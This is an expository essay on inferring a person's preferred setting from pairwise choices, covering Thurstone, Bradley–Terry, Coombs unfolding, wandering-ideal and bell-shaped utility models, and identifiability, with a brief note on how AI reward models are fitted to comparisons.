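# Estimating a most-preferred value from pairwise choices, and finding the peak of a learned reward

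## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Many things that people adjust to taste have a best amount, and both less and more are worse. Examples are the brightness of a reading lamp, the sugar in a cup of coffee and the length of a written answer. One way to find that amount is to show a person two versions at a time, ask which is better, and infer the favourite from the answers. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) studies how to locate a preference from such comparisons. It gives the usual reason for using them, which is that people find it hard to score things precisely and much easier to say which of two they prefer.

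An experimenter sets a lamp, whose dial runs from 0 to 10, to 4 and then to 7, and asks a person which setting is better for reading. The person says 7. The experimenter tries 5 against 9, then other pairs, perhaps a few dozen in all. The experimenter wants to use these answers to estimate the setting the person likes best and how uncertain that estimate is. In this example, the true answer is 6.

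A level is a setting on the dial, written a, b or x. The peak, x*, is the level the person likes best. Psychologists also call it the ideal point. A two-alternative forced choice is a trial in which the person must pick one of two options and cannot answer "equal".

### Why a peak is not a threshold

Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive, has many methods for finding a point on a scale from yes-or-no data. Most estimate a threshold, the stimulus level at which a person reaches a chosen success rate. The experimenter reads the threshold off a psychometric function, a curve that gives the probability of a certain response at each stimulus level.

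Treutwein (1995), in *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures*, gives a typical example. Observers saw nine stimuli at once and had to say which one contained a brief gap. With the shortest gap they were right 9.4 percent of the time, close to the one in nine expected from guessing. With long gaps they were right 97.6 percent of the time, and the remaining errors came from lapses, which are trials a person answers at random through inattention. The threshold was the gap length at which observers were right 55.5 percent of the time.

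A curve like this only rises, so it crosses 55.5 percent once, and the observer's success rate shows which way to change the gap. The procedure lengthens the gap if the observer fails too often and shortens it if the observer succeeds too often. Some of the procedures in Treutwein's review need no formula for the curve, only the assumption that it keeps rising.

Liking for the lamp rises up to 6 and then falls. If the person dislikes the light at some setting, the experimenter cannot tell from that answer which way to turn the dial, since 2 is too dim and 10 is too bright. Any degree of liking below the maximum occurs at two settings, and the experimenter cannot find the peak by looking for where the curve crosses a preset height. The curve is flat at the peak, so the person likes two settings close to it almost equally and chooses between them nearly at random. The experimenter also cannot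 score the choices as right or wrong, as was possible in the gap experiment, where the experimenter knew where the gap was.

Unlike single ratings, pairwise choices indicate the direction of the peak. A choice of 7 over 4 is evidence that the peak lies towards the upper end. Judging how strong that evidence is requires a theory of how people choose between levels.

### Two formulas for a noisy choice

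Utility is an unobserved number that measures how much a person likes an option. People do not always choose the option with the higher utility, so repeating a pair can be informative. Offered 4 and 7 ten times, the lamp's user might pick 7 eight times and 4 twice.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone made this inconsistency the basis of measurement. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), supposed that each look at a specimen produces some inner response, and declined to say whether the response was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. It fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever option happens to produce the larger response. Each option therefore has a scale value S, its most common response, and a spread σ around it. The general law also has a term for correlation between the two responses, and with every spread and correlation left free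 there are more unknowns than observations. Thurstone listed five cases with different simplifications. Case V is the simplest: every option has the same spread, and the responses are independent. The probability of choosing a over b is then

P(a over b) = Φ( (S(a) − S(b)) / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 is there because the difference between two independent noisy responses varies more than either response alone. If the person picks a three times out of four, Φ has the value 0.75 at 0.674, so the two scale values lie 0.674 × 1.414 = 0.95 spreads apart. Thurstone thought Case V fit for "rather coarse scaling" and wanted an experimental test before anyone assumed equal spreads.

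Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the other standard formula in 1952. It starts from positive "worths" π instead of fluctuating responses:

P(a over b) = π(a) / (π(a) + π(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))), with u = log π

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, came to the subject through taste testing, and credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with proposing the same model for chess in 1929. In one of Bradley's examples, tasters made 372 comparisons among four variations of a product, and the fitted worths of variations 1 to 4 were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. These give variation 2 a probability of 0.519 / (0.519 + 0.108) = 0.83 of being chosen over variation 1. Tasters actually chose it in 112 of 140 trials, or 80 percent. No taster compared variations 3 and 4, so the prediction for that pair, 62 percent in favour of variation 3, depends entirely on the model.

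In both formulas, the probability of choosing a over b is F(u(a) − u(b)), where the link function F turns a utility difference into a probability (Cattelan, 2012, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*). Thurstone's link function is normal, and Bradley and Terry's is logistic. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) places both in the family of random utility models, in which a person adds random noise to the utility of each option and chooses the option with the larger total. Normal noise gives Thurstone's formula, and noise from the lopsided Gumbel distribution gives Bradley and Terry's. Both are still used to judge sound, and *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) compares them for scales such as loudness and distortion.

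Bradley found that the logistic and normal curves give very similar results in applications, because they nearly match once the normal curve is stretched by a factor of 1.7. For example, a utility difference of 2 then gives a 0.88 probability of choosing the better option under either curve. The predictions differ substantially only when one option is much better than the other. At a utility difference of 6, the person picks the worse option about once in 400 trials under the logistic curve and about once in 5,000 under the normal. The choice of link function therefore mainly affects how much weight an analyst gives to a very surprising answer.

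For the lamp, a larger gap is that neither formula uses the dial's numerical position. Bradley–Terry treats settings 4, 5 and 7 as three unrelated options and gives no score to an untested setting such as 6.5. Comparing the eleven whole-number settings would yield eleven scores and a winner among them. To find a peak between the tested levels, or to learn about 6 from a comparison of 4 and 9, the analyst has to add an assumption about how utility depends on the level.

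### Coombs and the ideal point

Clyde Coombs, a mathematical psychologist who had studied under Thurstone at Chicago, supplied that missing piece in 1950 with a technique he called unfolding. *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* (Tversky, 1992), a memoir by a former student, describes the central idea, which is to place people and options on the same line. Each person has an ideal point on the line and prefers whichever option is nearer to it.

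Suppose the lamp's user ranks the settings 1, 4, 7 and 9 without error. If the user's peak is at 6, the distances are 5, 2, 1 and 3, so the order of preference is 7, 4, 9, 1. We can also estimate the peak from the order alone. Because the user prefers 7 to 4, the peak must be above 5.5, the point halfway between them. Because the user prefers 4 to 9, it must be below 6.5. The ranking therefore narrows the peak to an interval one unit wide on the dial. The technique is called unfolding because folding the line at 6 puts the settings in the user's order of preference, and recovering the line from the ranking reverses the fold.

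Under this rule, only seven of the 24 ways to rank the four settings are possible for a peak on this dial. For example, 1 and 9 can't both rank ahead of 4 and 7, because no point on the line is nearer to both ends than to the settings between them. Such a ranking would be a sign that the person was judging something other than brightness, or judging carelessly.

Coombs had a harder problem than the experimenter with the lamp. He wanted to use many people's rankings to recover the order of the options along a line that nobody had measured beforehand. On the dial, the positions are already known, and the experimenter only has to find the person's ideal point. Massimino and Davenport treat this easier task in any number of dimensions. They stress that an ideal-point model, in which too much of a feature can be as bad as too little, differs from the common recommender-system models, in which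 more of a liked feature is always better.

In Tversky's account, Coombs explained this shape of preferences by saying that most choices mix something good with something bad, and that "good things satiate" while "bad things escalate". For example, extra light helps a reader a great deal at first and then hardly at all, while glare starts small and gets rapidly worse. Beyond some brightness, the added glare outweighs the added help. Coombs also looked for ideal points in a laboratory experiment in Amsterdam in 1955–56, in which people chose between shades of grey. Thurstone had listed grey values among the things an observer could judge as "more" or "less", but Coombs's subjects chose by comparing the shades with their idea of a perfect grey. Tversky regarded the result as an elegant demonstration that measuring sensation requires ideal points.

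The argument from satiation and escalation shows only that utility is single-peaked, meaning that it rises up to the peak and falls after it. The distance rule also requires the two slopes to match, which the argument doesn't show. If glare sets in fast, a person whose peak is 6 may well prefer 4 to 7. An analyst who applied the distance rule to that choice would wrongly put the peak below 5.5, even if the person made the same choice many times.

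Coombs's original rule has no noise in it either, and noise can be added in more than one way. Thurstone let the options fluctuate. *A general recognition theory model for identifying an ideal stimulus* (Inglis, Bird and Ashby, 2022) lets the ideal fluctuate as well. For example, a person tasting coffee compares it with an imagined perfect cup, which is slightly different each time. x* is then the centre of a spread of ideals.

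### From answers to a belief about the peak

A response model combines these ingredients into a formula for the probability of each choice, given the two levels shown and the peak. With this formula, an analyst can use Bayes' rule to infer the peak from the choices. *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions* (Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann, 2005) sets out the method for threshold experiments, and the same logic applies here. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about the peak before seeing the answers. They multiply the prior at each candidate peak by the probability of the observed answers if that candidate were true, then rescale so that the total is one. The result is the posterior, which describes what they believe after seeing the answers.

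Suppose the peak is either 4 or 7, with even odds, and the person picks the setting nearer the peak 90 percent of the time. One choice of 7 over 4 raises the probability of a peak at 7 from 0.5 to 0.9. A second such choice raises it to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.988. If one trial in ten is a lapse, the person picks the nearer setting only 86 percent of the time, and the same two choices raise the probability to only 0.974. Kuss and colleagues include the lapse rate in their model for this reason.

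More trials usually narrow the posterior, but only for quantities that the choices carry information about. A quantity is identifiable if the choice probabilities determine it uniquely, so that unlimited data of the given kind would reveal it. Suppose the experimenter only shows 4 and 7, and the person picks 7 in 80 percent of trials. A peak at 6 with strong preferences fits that figure, and so does a peak at 9 with weak ones. More trials of the same pair would make the estimate of 80 percent more precise, but they wouldn't show which peak is right.

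Pairwise choices can reveal which setting a person likes best, but no set of pairs can reveal whether the person finds any of them pleasant. The choices depend only on differences in utility, and adding the same amount to every utility leaves those differences unchanged. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) works out how far each formula fixes its scale, and some formulas allow more than a shift. If Thurstone's spreads may differ between options, scale values of 1, 2 and 5 can produce exactly the same choice probabilities as values of 1, 2 and 6. The best of the three options is the same either way because the order is the same. But the spacing differs, and an analyst who draws a curve through the scores to find a peak between tested levels is relying on the spacing.

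### Reward models, and three decisions

Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the Bradley–Terry formula because nobody could write down a score for what people wanted from a system, but people could compare two examples of its behaviour. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues had people choose between pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They then fitted a neural network so that differences between its scores, put through the logistic curve, matched the choices. Developers of language models later did the same with pairs of written answers. Such a network is a reward model, a function fitted to comparisons so that preferred outputs score higher. Its score, the reward, serves as the utility when developers train the system to increase it. This training pushes the system towards wherever the fitted score is highest, so the location of that peak matters a good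 deal.

Fitting either a single number for a lamp or a network that scores essays requires choosing a response model. The choice between a normal and a logistic link matters less than the assumptions about how utility falls on each side of the peak and whether the noise comes from the options, the ideal or the person's attention.

The experimenter also has to choose which pairs to show. Massimino and Davenport point out that many possible comparisons are redundant, and they prove that the spread of the options matters. If the options are all close together in the middle of the range, nearly every comparison gives information about the same small region. If they are spread too widely, many comparisons have predictable answers.

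The remaining decision is whose peak to estimate. Thurstone first stated his law for one observer judging the same pair many times. Extending it to a group whose members each judge a pair once took an extra assumption, which he considered safe as long as the group was "not split in some curious way". Preferences about brightness or length may be split like this. If half the readers in an office prefer the lamp at 3 and the other half prefer it at 9, an estimate of 6 matches nobody's preference.

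## Choosing a model of how people choose between two levels

When one person adjusts the lamp for their own use, there is only one peak to estimate, and the analyst can turn to the response model. The model needs a utility for every point on the dial, including settings that nobody tests. A common starting point is a parabola with its top at the peak:

U(x) = −κ(x − x*)²

The sensitivity κ sets how fast utility falls with distance from the peak, relative to the noise in the person's choices. A setting one step from the peak has a utility of −κ, and one two steps away has a utility of −4κ. The parabola is symmetric about its peak, so it implies Coombs's distance rule.

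The wording of the question has to fit the model. *Comparisons vs. Preferences* distinguishes asking which coffee is sweeter from asking which coffee a person prefers for sweetness. Only the second answer depends on the person's ideal point. If the lamp's user interprets "which is better?" as "which is brighter?", the answers will be very consistent but give no information about the peak.

### How a preference becomes a threshold

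Call the lower of the two levels a and the upper one b. The difference in utility is

U(b) − U(a) = κ[(a − x*)² − (b − x*)²]

Factoring the difference of two squares gives

U(b) − U(a) = κ(b − a)(2x* − a − b)

The sum a + b is twice the midpoint m. Under a logistic link, the utility difference equals the log-odds of choosing b, meaning the logarithm of the probability of choosing b divided by the probability of choosing a. Therefore

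log-odds of choosing b over a = 2κ(b − a)(x* − m)

For settings 4 and 7, the midpoint is 5.5 and the separation, d = b − a, is 3. With the peak at 6, the log-odds are 2κ × 3 × 0.5 = 3κ. If the user picks 7 in 80 percent of trials, the log-odds are 1.39 and κ is about 0.46. With the peak at 9, the log-odds are 21κ, so the same 80 percent gives a κ of about 0.066. Choices between a single pair of settings therefore can't distinguish a strong preference that peaks at 6 from a weak one that peaks at 9.

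With κ still at 0.46 and pairs always two steps apart, the user picks 5 over 3 in 98 percent of trials, 6 over 4 in 86 percent, 7 over 5 in 50 percent, 8 over 6 in 14 percent and 9 over 7 in 2 percent. Plotted against the midpoint of each pair, these percentages form an ordinary psychometric function that falls instead of rising and crosses 50 percent at 6, the peak. Unlike the liking for a single setting, which rises and then falls, this probability only falls, so an experimenter can look for the peak as if it were a threshold, with the midpoint as the stimulus.

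Researchers in several fields have arrived at this formula, usually with a normal link. DeSarbo, De Soete and Eliashberg (1987), in *A New Stochastic Multidimensional Unfolding Model*, used it to place consumers and brands of painkiller on one map. *A probabilistic IRT model for unfolding preference data* (1989) also combines squared distance with a process like Thurstone's. In DeSarbo and colleagues' version, each option's utility is minus the squared distance plus normal noise of spread σ, so on a single dial the probability of choosing b is Φ(2d(x* − m)/(σ√2)). κ is a ratio because making the parabola steeper has exactly the same effect as reducing the noise, and choices alone can't separate the two.

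Political scientists use the same formula for votes in a legislature, where the two levels are the policies that would follow from a yes and a no. Voteview's *The Quadratic Utility Model* shows that the formula is equivalent to a standard item response model, the kind that examiners use to score tests. The peak corresponds to a student's ability and the midpoint to a question's difficulty, while the separation determines how sharply the question divides strong students from weak ones. In a legislature, the analyst has to estimate the midpoint and separation for every vote. The experimenter with the lamp chose both, so only x* and κ have to be estimated. Ordinary logistic regression can do this, with d and d × m as the two predictors and no constant term. The coefficient on d estimates 2κx* and the coefficient on d × m estimates −2κ, so dividing the first by the second and reversing the sign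 gives the estimated peak.

### Whether a wider pair is an easier choice

The formula multiplies the log-odds by the separation between the two settings. For example, the pairs 5 and 6, 4 and 7, 2 and 9, and 1 and 10 all have a midpoint of 5.5, and in each pair the upper setting is one step nearer the peak. With κ at 0.46, the formula predicts that the user picks the upper setting in 61, 80, 96 and 98 percent of trials. The first figure is plausible because 5 and 6 look much alike, but it is less obvious that anyone would pick a glaring lamp over one that is nearly off almost every time.

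Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, let the reliability of a choice depend on the pair. They multiply the difference in squared distances by a factor k, and give three examples of how k might depend on the separation. On a single dial, these become:

- Constant: k = k₀, so the log-odds are 2k₀d(x* − m). This is the formula above, with k₀ as κ.
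- Normalized: k = k₀/(2d), so the log-odds are k₀(x* − m). The separation cancels, and all four pairs are equally easy.
- Decaying: k = k₀e^(−2d), so the log-odds are 2k₀de^(−2d)(x* − m). Choices get easier as the pair widens, up to a separation of 0.5, and then harder again.

The 0.5 in the decaying version is in the units of the map of foods that Canal and colleagues used. On a dial from 0 to 10, the unchanged formula would make the log-odds at a separation of 3 about one twenty-fifth of those at half a step. To use this version for the lamp, an analyst has to add a length that sets how quickly reliability decays. For example, replacing e^(−2d) with e^(−d/3) makes choices easiest at a separation of three steps.

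In all three versions, the user picks each level half the time when the pair's midpoint m is at the peak x*, because x* − m is then zero and so is any multiple of it. The choice of version matters when the experimenter uses narrow pairs on one side of the peak and wide pairs on the other. Suppose the user picks 6 over 5 in 80 percent of trials and 3 over 10 in 80 percent. Under normalized noise, the estimated peak is 6, halfway between the two midpoints of 5.5 and 6.5. Under constant noise, the estimate is 6.375, because the wide pair would give a much more lopsided result than the narrow one unless the peak were close to the wide pair's midpoint. More trials of the same two pairs won't correct the error from using the wrong version, but using equal separations on both sides avoids it.

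Canal and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake on a four-dimensional map. They generated answers with normal, normalized noise, while the estimator assumed logistic, decaying noise. Over 80 comparisons, the estimates were worse than when the assumption was right, though their methods for choosing pairs still beat the older ones. They set k₀ using 958,479 human judgments about which of two foods was more like a third. But they simulated the people stating preferences, so the experiment shows how much a wrong noise model worsened the estimates but not which model describes people.

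### A peak that moves between trials

Noise may also come from the ideal itself, which Inglis and colleagues let vary with memory, mood and other factors. De Soete, Carroll and DeSarbo had already built a model of pairwise choices on the same idea in *The wandering ideal point model* (1986).

On a single dial the consequences are easy to work out. Let y be the ideal on a given trial, drawn from a normal distribution with mean x* and spread σ. The person picks the nearer setting, so they pick the upper one whenever y is above the midpoint. This happens with probability

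P(b over a) = Φ((x* − m)/σ)

In this model, the choice probability doesn't depend on how far apart the two settings are. With the peak at 6 and σ at 0.6, the user picks the upper setting in 80 percent of trials for every pair centred on 5.5. For a single dial, this is the normalized version of Canal and colleagues' model with a normal link instead of a logistic one. The two links are too similar to distinguish with a few dozen trials, so the analyst can use either formula without deciding which account of the noise is true.

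The formula also applies to settings of 5.49 and 5.51, which nobody could tell apart. A more realistic version adds an error to how bright each setting looks. If these errors are independent and normal with spread τ, the person sees the two settings in the right order with probability q = Φ(d/(τ√2)). The ideal lies above the apparent midpoint with probability r = Φ((x* − m)/√(σ² + τ²/2)). The person picks the upper setting if both happen or if neither does, so the probability of that choice is qr + (1 − q)(1 − r). When τ is one step, q is 0.76 for settings one step apart and 0.998 for settings four steps apart. The correction matters only for pairs that are close together, where it moves the choice probability towards 50 percent.

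A wandering peak differs from every model in which each setting has one fixed utility, including Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's Case V. Settings 4 and 8 are equally far from a peak at 6, so the user chooses evenly between them. In a fixed-utility model, 4 and 8 must then have equal utilities and beat 3 equally often. With constant noise and κ at 0.46, each beats 3 in 91 percent of trials. Under the wandering-peak model with σ at 0.6, the user picks 4 over 3 in more than 99 percent of trials, because 3 is nearer only when that trial's ideal is below 3.5. The user picks 8 over 3 in only 80 percent of trials, because 3 is nearer whenever the ideal is below 5.5.

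Carroll and De Soete, in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior*, illustrate the same pattern with holidays. A traveller who can't decide between Hawaii and Acapulco will always take Hawaii plus a dollar over Hawaii alone. With fixed utilities, the traveller would also always take Hawaii plus a dollar over Acapulco, which is absurd.

The property that fails here is called strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that if a person usually picks a over b and usually picks b over c, the rate at which they pick a over c is at least the larger of those two rates. The wandering-peak model implies only moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires the rate for a over c to be at least the smaller of the two. Carroll and De Soete thought that the strong version almost always fails only when options differ in more than one respect. The lamp example shows that it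 can fail when the options differ only in the setting of a single dial, if the peak lies between them.

Their real data came from 234 undergraduates, who compared nine celebrities (politicians, film stars and athletes) in pairs and said which of each pair they would rather interview for 15 minutes. Thurstone's Case V fitted the choices poorly, and a wandering ideal in two dimensions fitted them well. This is evidence against fixed utilities for the group, but only weak evidence that any one student's ideal moved, because the analysis treated the students as repetitions of a single person and so couldn't distinguish wandering from differences between students. DeSarbo and colleagues point out that estimating a separate wandering ideal for each person requires repeated comparisons from that person. The lamp's experimenter can collect these, provided that the user doesn't remember and repeat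 earlier answers.

### A utility that flattens far from the peak

Under a parabola, one more step in the wrong direction always hurts more than the step before. For a user whose peak is 6, a setting of 1 has 11κ more utility than a setting of 0. With κ at 0.46, the user would pick 1 in 99 percent of trials, although the lamp is close to useless at either setting. A bell-shaped utility avoids this:

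U(x) = β exp(−(x − x*)²/(2s²))

Here β is the height of the bell in units of noise, and s is its width. Near the peak, the bell is almost identical to a parabola with κ = β/(2s²). Far from the peak it flattens, so the difference in value between two bad settings shrinks towards zero and the user chooses almost at random. With β = 5 and s = 2, the user picks 7 over 4 in 80 percent of trials, as before, but picks 1 over 0 in only 54 percent.

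Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, compared the two shapes using votes in legislatures. They describe a legislator who wants no new fighter jets and has to choose between buying 998 and 1,000. Under a parabola, the legislator cares 17 times as much about this choice as about a choice between 58 and 60, whereas under a bell the legislator hardly cares whether the number is 998 or 1,000.

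Carroll and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two shapes with a weight α, where 0 means a parabola and 1 means a bell. The method recovered the right shape from simulated votes, with estimates of 0.05 when the true shape was a parabola and 0.99 when it was a bell. The estimate was 0.996 for the United States Senate of 2005–07 and similarly high for the European Parliament, the French Fourth Republic and California's legislature.

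These results favour a flattening utility, but they are less direct than an experiment with a lamp. Carroll and colleagues had to estimate the policies' positions along with everything else, so the positions could shift to make a given shape fit. They also cite laboratory work on how people judge the similarity of lights and sounds, in which the experimenters controlled the positions. That work supports a bell-shaped curve too, if people judge an option by its similarity to their ideal.

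The shape of the utility had little effect on the estimated ideal points. For the 2005–07 Senate, the estimates from a purely parabolic model had a correlation of 0.95 with those from the mixture. This is reassuring if the goal is to learn which senators are more conservative, because a high correlation means that the relative positions are nearly the same. But someone setting a lamp needs the value itself. The bell's symmetry is a better reason not to worry about the shape on the dial, because the user still chooses evenly between two levels when their midpoint is at the peak. None of the models so far keeps that property if utility falls faster on one side of the peak than on the other.

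### Comparing every level with the same reference

Experimenters often keep one option fixed, such as the current setting or the factory default, and compare every other level with it. Take a second user, whose peak is 5.5, and a reference of 3. Putting the test level x and the reference into the central formula gives

log-odds of choosing x over 3 = κ(x − 3)(8 − x)

The log-odds are zero at x = 3 and x = 8, so the choice curve crosses 50 percent twice. With κ at 0.46, the user picks the test level in 6 percent of trials when it is 2 or 9, 86 percent when it is 4 or 7, and 95 percent when it is 5.5.

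An analyst who fits a standard rising curve to such data and takes the 50 percent point as the peak will report 3 or 8, and both are wrong. The crossing at 3 would occur for any user, because the two options are identical there. The crossing at 8 occurs because the user likes that setting as much as the reference. Since 3 and 8 are equally good, the peak must be halfway between them, at 5.5. In general, if the peak is x*, a reference r produces its other crossing at 2x* − r.

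The crossing at 8 gives a better estimate of the peak than the top of the curve does. The user's rate of choosing the test level falls from 61 percent at 7.8 to 38 percent at 8.2, but rises by less than one percentage point between 5 and 5.5, so the crossing is much easier to locate. Because the peak is the average of the crossing and the known reference, an error of 0.4 in the crossing becomes an error of only 0.2 in the peak.

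The top of the curve also depends more on the model. If every setting has a fixed utility and the noise is the same for all pairs, the setting that beats the reference most often is the best one. If the peak instead wanders by 0.6, the user picks a test level just above 3 almost every time, one at 5.5 in 98 percent of trials, and one at 7 in 80 percent. The curve then has no maximum at the peak, but it still crosses 50 percent at 8.

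The experimenter has to choose a reference that puts a separate second crossing on the dial. With a reference of 0, the matching setting for this user would be 11, which is off the dial. The test level would win nearly everywhere, so the experimenter would have to infer the peak from small differences between high percentages. With the reference at the peak, the two crossings merge, and no other setting wins more than half the time.

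### Asking for a direction

An experimenter can also show one level and ask whether the person would like more or less. Shepherd, Simon and colleagues (2021) did this in *Patient-Preferred Prosthetic Ankle-Foot Alignment for Ramps and Level-Ground Walking* with people who had lost a leg below the knee. Participants walked on a prosthetic ankle with a motor that could change its angle between steps. At each angle, they said whether they would prefer the toes to point further up or down.

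Each person had 35 trials on level ground, with the same plan for walking up and down a 10-degree ramp. The first 14 trials presented seven equally spaced angles twice each, in random order. A Bayesian procedure chose the angles for the other 21, concentrating on the region where the person's answers changed. Shepherd and colleagues then fitted a cumulative normal curve to the answers by maximum likelihood and took its 50 percent point as the preferred angle.

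The mean preferred angle on level ground was 0.5 degrees toes-up from the position a prosthetist had set. People wanted the toes 7.8 degrees further up when climbing than on level ground, and 5.3 degrees further down when descending. The adjustments for climbing ranged from 2.9 to 15.7 degrees across individuals. But each person was fairly consistent. On level ground, when the angle was 1.5 degrees away from the preferred one, people asked for a change toward it 84 percent of the time.

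This 1.5 degrees corresponds to σ in the wandering-peak model. If a person compares level x with an ideal that varies by σ, the probability of asking for more is Φ((x* − x)/σ), which is the wandering-peak formula with a single level in place of the midpoint. In that model, a directional question at 5.5 on the lamp gives as much information about the peak as a choice between 4 and 7. The directional question also doesn't require assuming that liking falls equally fast on both sides, because a person above their peak should ask for less however steep the slope is.

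However, the method assumes that people have an internal standard and know which way to move to reach it. Shepherd and colleagues gave participants time to form one by walking at different angles, but several still had trouble connecting the words to what they felt. They excluded one of the eight recruits from the analysis because that person could not give usable preferences. Another kept forgetting which direction was which and could not follow the standard procedure on the ramps. Shepherd and colleagues had chosen directional questions to reduce the number of trials, since long sessions risk fatigue and skin damage. For clinics, they thought it more promising to let patients choose between settings A and B or adjust the setting themselves.

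People can answer consistently and still be judging by the wrong standard. Someone who reliably asks for more below 8 degrees and less above it might prefer 6 after trying both. Participants also rated the comfort of the socket that holds the leg, and for climbing these ratings peaked at 5.5 degrees, while the mean preferred angle was 8.4. The gap may be harmless, because socket comfort is only part of what makes an ankle good to walk on. A direct check would be to have each person compare their estimated peak with nearby angles, without telling them which is which. Assuming that the standard is right is much safer for a lamp than for an ankle, because "too bright" is an everyday judgment.

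### Evidence for one model over another

The most direct test of the noise assumption is to change the separation between the two levels while keeping their midpoint the same. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the lamp's user, whose peak is at 6, would pick the upper setting. Every model uses the parameters above, and the decaying version uses e^(−d/3) with k₀ = 1.25, so that all the models give the same percentage for the choice between 4 and 7.

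| Pair | Constant noise | Normalized noise or wandering peak | Decaying noise | Flattening utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 61 | 80 | 71 | 64 |
| 4 and 7 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 and 9 | 96 | 80 | 70 | 72 |
| 1 and 10 | 98 | 80 | 64 | 61 |
| 0 and 1 | 99 | over 99 | over 99 | 54 |

In 40 trials of 2 against 9, the user would choose 9 about 38 times under constant noise and about 32 times under normalized noise, a large enough gap to be useful. Under a flattening utility, the user would choose 9 about 29 times, but chance could easily produce that result under normalized noise too. Decaying noise and a flattening utility give similar predictions in the first four rows. Their predictions differ for 0 against 1, where the settings are close together but both far from the peak, and 20 trials of that pair would usually be enough to tell which model fits. Lapses are unlikely to affect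 this test much, because answering at random in one trial out of 20 would lower a rate of 99 percent only to about 97.

Comparing 4 and 8 with each other and then each with 3 tests whether settings have fixed utilities at all. The two sides of the peak don't have to match, because if 4 and 8 aren't equally good, the experimenter can adjust one until the user chooses evenly between them. The experimenter then checks whether both beat 3 equally often. A clear difference would rule out constant noise with any fixed utility, whether it is shaped like a parabola or a bell or is lopsided.

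Instead of choosing between constant and normalized noise, an analyst can write the log-odds as k × d^p × (x* − m) and estimate p from the data. Noise is constant when p is 1 and normalized when p is 0. Carroll and colleagues did something similar with α, and their results show how much data such an estimate can need. They could not distinguish a parabola from a bell in an early attempt with nine Supreme Court justices and 213 votes. With 31 justices and 4,333 decisions, they estimated α at 0.998. An experimenter with a known dial needs far less data, but a session of 30 or 40 choices, mostly close to the peak, will usually leave p uncertain. The analyst should therefore compute the peak under both constant and normalized noise. If the two estimates differ by more than the user would notice, the remaining trials should use pairs of equal separation on either side of the peak.

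## Checking that the planned comparisons can reveal the peak

Some sets of pairs cannot locate the peak, however often the user answers them. The experimenter can check for this before the session by working out whether two different peaks would produce the same choice probabilities for every planned pair. If they would, the peak is not identifiable from those pairs and the experimenter has to change the plan. To keep the checks simple, we assume that there is one user and one dial, and that the user gets exactly the setting they choose.

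### What a majority of choices reveals

Suppose the person picks a over b whenever U(a) − U(b) + e is positive, where e is random noise that is as likely to favour a as b by any given amount. If the two levels are equally good, each wins half the time. If a is better, b wins only when the noise favours b by more than a's advantage, which happens less than half the time as long as small errors are possible. The peak has a higher utility than every other level, so it beats each of them more than half the time. Voting theorists call such an option the Condorcet winner, or majority winner.

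This argument doesn't depend on the link function. The noise can also differ between pairs, because the better level is still chosen more than 50 percent of the time under constant, normalized or decaying noise. Lapses move every percentage towards 50 but never past it. The argument also holds if the user's ideal varies between occasions with a normal distribution centered on x*, because on most occasions the ideal is nearer to x* than to any one other level. Replacing utility with an increasing function of itself, such as its cube, doesn't change the ranking of the levels, so the peak stays the same.

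The requirement that noise favour neither side also allows skewed errors on the individual options. If those errors are independent and come from the same distribution, the difference between them is symmetric. The Gumbel errors behind Bradley–Terry are an example.

An experimenter can't compare the peak with every other point on a continuous dial, so she needs to know that a finite number of pairs will do. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) shows how to estimate a subject's preference from such data. In its statistical model, the experimenter draws pairs at random from the whole range, and the subject is more likely than not to pick the option he prefers. From the preferences she considers possible, she then selects the one that the fewest observed choices contradict. As the choices accumulate, the selected preference converges to the subject's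 own, even if she doesn't know how often he makes mistakes or on which pairs.

For example, suppose the lamp's user picks 7 over 4, 4 over 9, 8 over 5 and 6 over 7, and the experimenter considers every preference that follows Coombs's distance rule. A peak between 5.5 and 6.5 contradicts only the choice of 8 over 5, while any peak below 5.5 or above 6.5 contradicts two choices. The estimate is therefore the interval from 5.5 to 6.5.

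Ignoring the link function loses information, because this method gives a 95 percent preference no more weight per trial than a 55 percent one. For preferences that follow the distance rule, Chambers and colleagues' upper bound on the number of choices needed grows about sixteenfold each time the target error is halved. A logistic regression with the right link needs only about four times as many choices. The bound may overstate the number needed, but it may explain why analysts with a few dozen trials usually assume a link.

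The theorem also puts two conditions on the preferences that the experimenter considers possible. One is local strictness, which rules out whole regions of indifference. A user who finds every setting from 5 to 7 equally good violates it, and has a best range instead of a peak. The other is that this set of preferences must be closed, meaning that a sequence of preferences in the set can't converge to something outside it. Chambers and colleagues illustrate what goes wrong otherwise with a subject who prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, in an experiment that never offers 0. His choices fit that preference, but they also fit one in which 0 is as good as 1 and utility drops sharply just above 0. Adding more pairs narrows the interval where the drop could occur but never rules it out.

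The same thing could happen with the lamp if the pairs never included 0, because the user might like the lamp off as much as at its best setting, and choices among the other settings wouldn't show it. Assuming single-peakedness rules this out. To meet the closedness condition as well, the experimenter can assume that utility rises and falls at rates between two fixed positive limits, much as Chambers and colleagues do in an example about consumption over time.

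### Noise that favours one side

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out in *Time Will Tell* that choices reveal no preferences unless the analyst either makes an assumption about the distribution of noise or has further data, such as response times. They define the better option as the one with the higher average utility, so an option can win most of its comparisons and still be worse if it wins by small margins and loses by large ones.

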